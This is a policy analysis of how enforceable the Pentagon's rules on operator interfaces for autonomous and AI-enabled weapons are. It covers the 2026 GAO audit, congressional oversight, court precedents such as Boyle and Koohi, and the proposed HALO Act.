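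GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, is the closest thing to a public audit in this field. It examined the department's policy on "responsible AI." GAO surveyed officials working on 10 projects, including software that identifies targets. According to NPR, four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the projects after deployment. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) states the first finding more strongly, reporting that none of those four projects' requirements matched the tenets.

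These results are worrying, but the audit did not test the interface clauses. The six tenets come from a memo that the deputy secretary signed in May 2021. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that "it's not a department instruction." A project may therefore depart from the tenets without breaking a binding rule, whereas a confusing weapon console violates a directive. A project could also neglect the tenets and still have a good display.

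The figure of four out of ten is not an estimate for the whole department. GAO selected which parts of the department to examine, and the survey covered fewer than 3 percent of the 378 uses of AI that the department reported in February 2026. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage.

The staffing finding is more relevant to interfaces. The Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, and GAO reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit, adds that the council coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The division belongs to the chief digital and AI officer, who must help write testable requirements under the directive. If nobody there has time for this work, each program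 office will have to decide for itself what a weapon's AI must show the operator.

The chief digital and AI officer has also lost some independence. The officer reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved the position under the authority of the under secretary for research and engineering, who shares the job of writing those requirements.

GAO made two recommendations, on the council's role and on staffing. The department agreed with both but had carried out neither by October 22, a GAO representative told NPR. GAO can't compel the department to act and can do little more than appeal to Congress. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to follow GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

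### Congress

Congress could force a change if enough members wanted one. For example, it could withhold part of a drone battery's budget until the department reports how many operators tested the display and how many misread it. Its committees can subpoena documents and call officials to testify, and Congress can write the interface clauses into law.

Individual members of Congress have much less power. The June letter from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) about the directive's revision has no legal force, and the department could miss the letter's deadline without penalty.

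Congress also has limited information. The annual reports it now requires on lethal autonomous weapons cover approvals, waivers and reviews, but do not have to include operator error rates. If one operator in ten misread "AUTO", a committee that never learned of it would have no reason to withhold money. Congress is therefore best at responding to failures that others have already found.

### Can outsiders sue over internal policy?

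Courts usually would not enforce the interface clauses, though they do sometimes make agencies follow their own rules. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled that the attorney general could not bypass regulations that let an immigration board use its own judgment in a deportation case. But those regulations were published, and they protected the person in front of the court.

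Courts treat an agency's internal instructions differently from its regulations. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told a woman that she was ineligible for benefits and did not advise her to apply in writing, although the agency's manual instructed employees to do so. She lost about a year of benefits. The Supreme Court ruled against her because the manual had "no legal force." Directive 3000.09 carries more weight inside its department than a claims manual does, but it is also an instruction to staff and contains no commitments to the people a weapon might hit.

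Someone challenging a console in court would face other obstacles. A plaintiff has to show an actual or imminent injury, which is difficult before the weapon has hurt anyone, and the console's design may be classified. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging federal agencies, also excludes military authority exercised "in the field in time of war." That exclusion would not cover buying a console at an office in Virginia, but judges would still be wary. In *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), students asked the courts to supervise the Ohio National Guard's training and weapons after its troops killed four people at Kent State University. The Supreme Court refused, saying that few subjects were less suited to judges.

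The directive could matter more in a claim for damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, except over decisions that involve discretion. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine, the Supreme Court held that this exception does not protect officials who ignore a policy that "specifically prescribes a course of action." A rule that launches must stop within 0.5 second would leave officials no discretion, but the directive's clauses use vague terms such as "readily understandable," which leave enough discretion to protect the government.

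### *Boyle*, *Koohi* and the companies

David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, part of United Technologies. He argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, against the water pressure, and because other equipment obstructed its handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

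In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court created a defense for military contractors by a vote of five to four. A company is not liable for a design defect under state law if three things are true:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment conformed to them
- the company warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not

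The Court reasoned that the government should be free to choose military designs, and that companies would pass the cost of lawsuits on to it. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to apply the new test.

*Boyle* has an odd consequence for consoles. If a contract only repeats "readily understandable," the company chooses the display, and a court may find that the government approved nothing precise. The company could then be liable. If the contract specifies the wording, size and position of the mode label, a company that follows it is much safer, even if crews misread the label. A precise specification therefore gives the contracting officer more power over the company and injured people less. (Detailed government review of the company's drawings can also count as approval, so a vague contract doesn't always leave the company exposed.)

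The warning condition still gives a company a strong reason to tell the government if the company's own tests show that operators confuse two modes. A company that keeps quiet may lose the defense.

In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), families of people killed when the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system, claiming that its design was defective. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of both sets of claims.

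The court relied on a part of the Federal Tort Claims Act that excludes claims arising from combat "during time of war." Congress had not declared war on Iran, but the court decided that the fighting in the Gulf counted as a time of war. It then applied the same reasoning to the companies, because the law does not require the military to take reasonable care toward people it directs force against in combat. Letting the families sue the companies would have imposed that duty indirectly.

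The court rejected the argument that judges can never examine military decisions, but it decided the case on the combat exclusion and so did not rule on whether the Aegis displays were defective. The families eventually received money through diplomacy. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to settle Iran's case at the International Court of Justice.

The table shows roughly who could sue over a misleading display.

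| Accident | Claim against the government | Claim against the company |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon kills a foreign civilian in combat | Barred, as in *Koohi* | Probably barred, as in *Koohi* |
| The weapon kills a US service member in combat | Barred | Probably barred |
| The weapon kills a US service member in training | Barred | Possible, unless *Boyle* applies |
| The weapon injures a civilian during a test in the United States | Possible, unless the decision involved discretion | Possible, unless *Boyle* applies |

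*Feres v. United States* (1950) bars service members from suing the government over injuries connected with their service. For suits against the manufacturer, the best precedent is *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft* (1993), in which a federal trial court dismissed claims by the families of Marines killed by an American missile in the Gulf War. Courts therefore offer the least recourse in combat, where a bad weapon display is most likely to kill someone.

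### What the HALO Act would change

Several members of Congress want to put rules for autonomous weapons into law. Of their bills, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act (S. 4697), has the most detailed interface duties. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on June 8. Much of its text resembles the 2023 directive, with some important differences.

| Subject | 2023 directive | HALO Act |
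|---|---|---|
| Who does what | Showing operators' and the system's actions is an example ("such as by") | Showing them is part of the duty ("including by") |
| Feedback | "Transparent" | "Timely," in real time or nearly so, and covering the quality and sufficiency of the data |
| On and off | Procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Procedures to activate, terminate and disable all functions |
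| Records | Data sources must be auditable | Records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions |
| Weapons covered | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with or without AI | Only those that use AI to choose, rank, recommend or engage targets or courses of action |

The feedback on data is the best addition. If heavy rain hid half the sky from the drone battery's radar, the battery's display might correctly report automatic mode and no faults, even though its labels were based on very little data. The HALO Act would require the display to show the operator that the data was this limited. The duty to record operators' actions would also help investigators, although the bill doesn't clearly require recording what the screen showed.

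The bill also uses the phrase "concrete, testable requirements," but applies it to the department's AI ethical principles and its plan for responsible AI, not to the interface duties. One of those principles covers the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves, so some of the requirements could cover the off switch. The directive goes further for most of a display because it calls for testable requirements for everything that isn't AI. The bill also says that tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment, which makes this check optional even though it is the most important one when eight drones arrive in 30 seconds.

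Some fast defenses would be exempt from all the interface duties. The exemption applies if there is too little time for a person to authorize each engagement and nobody could reasonably foresee death or serious injury. It covers systems used only against incoming rockets, missiles and similar threats, "or" unmanned aircraft systems. Schiff's text presumably refers to defenses *against* drones, but it can also be read as exempting drones themselves. On the more likely reading, the drone battery could be exempt because its operators have so little time. The department could not easily use this exemption for a weapon like Patriot, since after 2003 anyone could foresee that it might kill a friendly pilot.

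### Remedies in the bill

The strongest remedy comes soon after the bill takes effect. The Secretary would have to review every covered weapon in use and attest to Congress whether each one complies. The Secretary "shall immediately cease all use" of any weapon that fails. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the duties would begin on June 30 and the review would be due by December 27.

However, the plan for fixing each failed weapon must include any justification for its "continued use" in the meantime, which would make little sense if nobody could use the weapon. A court might read the stop on use as absolute, but the department would surely argue that a good justification allows it to keep using the weapon.

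The mandatory stop also applies only to weapons already in use when the act takes effect. For later weapons, the bill relies on reviews before development and fielding, and on a report every six months listing weapons whose compliance the department can't certify. The report would have to include any legal justification for keeping those weapons in the field, which suggests that Schiff expects some to stay there.

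The bill does not give victims a right to sue, and Supreme Court decisions since the 1970s have made judges reluctant to infer one that Congress didn't write. Courts would therefore probably decide *Koohi* the same way if the bill became law. The bill sets no fines or prison terms, but it calls for procedures that let people who build, test or use military AI report violations. It has no equivalent of the directive's waiver for urgent military need.

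### Where the bills stand

The Senate referred the HALO Act to its Armed Services Committee on the day Schiff introduced it, and the bill does not appear to have advanced since. Two days later, the committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely follows a rival bill from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes much of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force.

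The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, so putting human judgment into law has bipartisan support. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The House committee's version would instead have the Pentagon update its own directive and take account of many of the same issues. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the final act.

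The final act was not yet law in early December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, still had a blank for its bill number. The section headings in its procurement and research titles include standards for autonomous defenses against small drones, but none mentions human judgment or operator interfaces. This omission is weak evidence that Congress dropped the Senate's rules, because Congress put its previous reporting duties on autonomous weapons in Title X, which comes after the procurement and research titles.

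### Five tests

An enforceable design rule should bind the people it addresses, be possible to check, be checked by someone outside the organization buying the weapon, carry a consequence for violations, and be hard to change when it becomes inconvenient. The table applies these tests to the interface duties in the directive and the HALO Act.

| Test | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | HALO Act, if enacted |
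|---|---|---|
| Binding | **Yes**, within the department. Companies only through contracts | **Yes**, within the department, but for fewer weapons |
| Checkable | **Partly.** Gross failures are clear, but there are no times or error rates | **Partly.** "All functions" and "real time" are easier to check, but there are still no error rates |
| Independently checked | **Partly.** Senior officials outside the program review some weapons | **Partly.** Similar reviews, plus a list of failures for Congress |
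| Sanctioned | **Partly.** Officials can refuse approval or discipline staff, but nothing is automatic | **Partly.** An order to stop use, weakened by the "continued use" provision |
| Hard to change | **No.** The deputy secretary can reissue it | **Yes.** Congress would have to amend the law |

If "yes" counts as 1 and "partly" as half, the directive scores 2.5 out of 5 and the bill 3.5. These scores are rough, and someone who trusts Congress to read compliance reports would score the bill higher on independent checking. Still, the bill clearly leads on only one test, permanence, because it would make the interface duties much harder to remove but not much more precise.

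The two also cover different weapons, which the scores don't reflect. For an exempt battery that defends a base against drones, the directive's score of 2.5 is better than nothing.

### The case for internal policy

Some of the directive's weaknesses are also reasons to prefer it, starting with how quickly the department can change it. If a new kind of display turns out to confuse operators, the deputy secretary can change the rule by signing a revision, while Congress usually has to wait for the next defense bill. The HALO Act shows the risk of fixing requirements in law. It refers to the department's AI principles and responsible AI plan as they stood on January 1, 2025, so the department could write better versions and still have to follow the old ones.

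The department can change the interface clauses quickly, but it has hardly done so. The three clauses stayed the same for ten years, and the 2023 edits were small. An official can also weaken a rule as quickly as improve it. The department has to tell the defense committees about a change, but it doesn't need their consent.

Expertise is a better argument, because people who have worked with these weapons are less likely to write a rule that doesn't fit them. The HALO Act calls for procedures to terminate "all" functions, which doesn't fit a missile that can't be recalled. It also requires interfaces that make a "designated commander" exercise ultimate judgment, and defines that person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, this definition could require a drone battery's interface to involve a four-star general on another continent.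 A committee can fix such mistakes, but the department's engineers would probably have caught them sooner.

Congress could use that expertise without leaving everything to the department. A statute could require every weapon's program office to set an error rate and a decision time before testing begins, explain both numbers, and report the results. The department would still choose the numbers and could revise them for each weapon. This would make the interface duties easier to check than they are under either text, without writing into law a figure that suits missiles but not drones.

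Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer in a courtroom. A public lawsuit about a battery's display could reveal that the crew often fails to notice a frozen data link, and an enemy who learned this would know to jam the link before attacking. The objection is much weaker against a statute, because the congressional defense committees already receive classified information, and the department could give them the test results in a classified annex.
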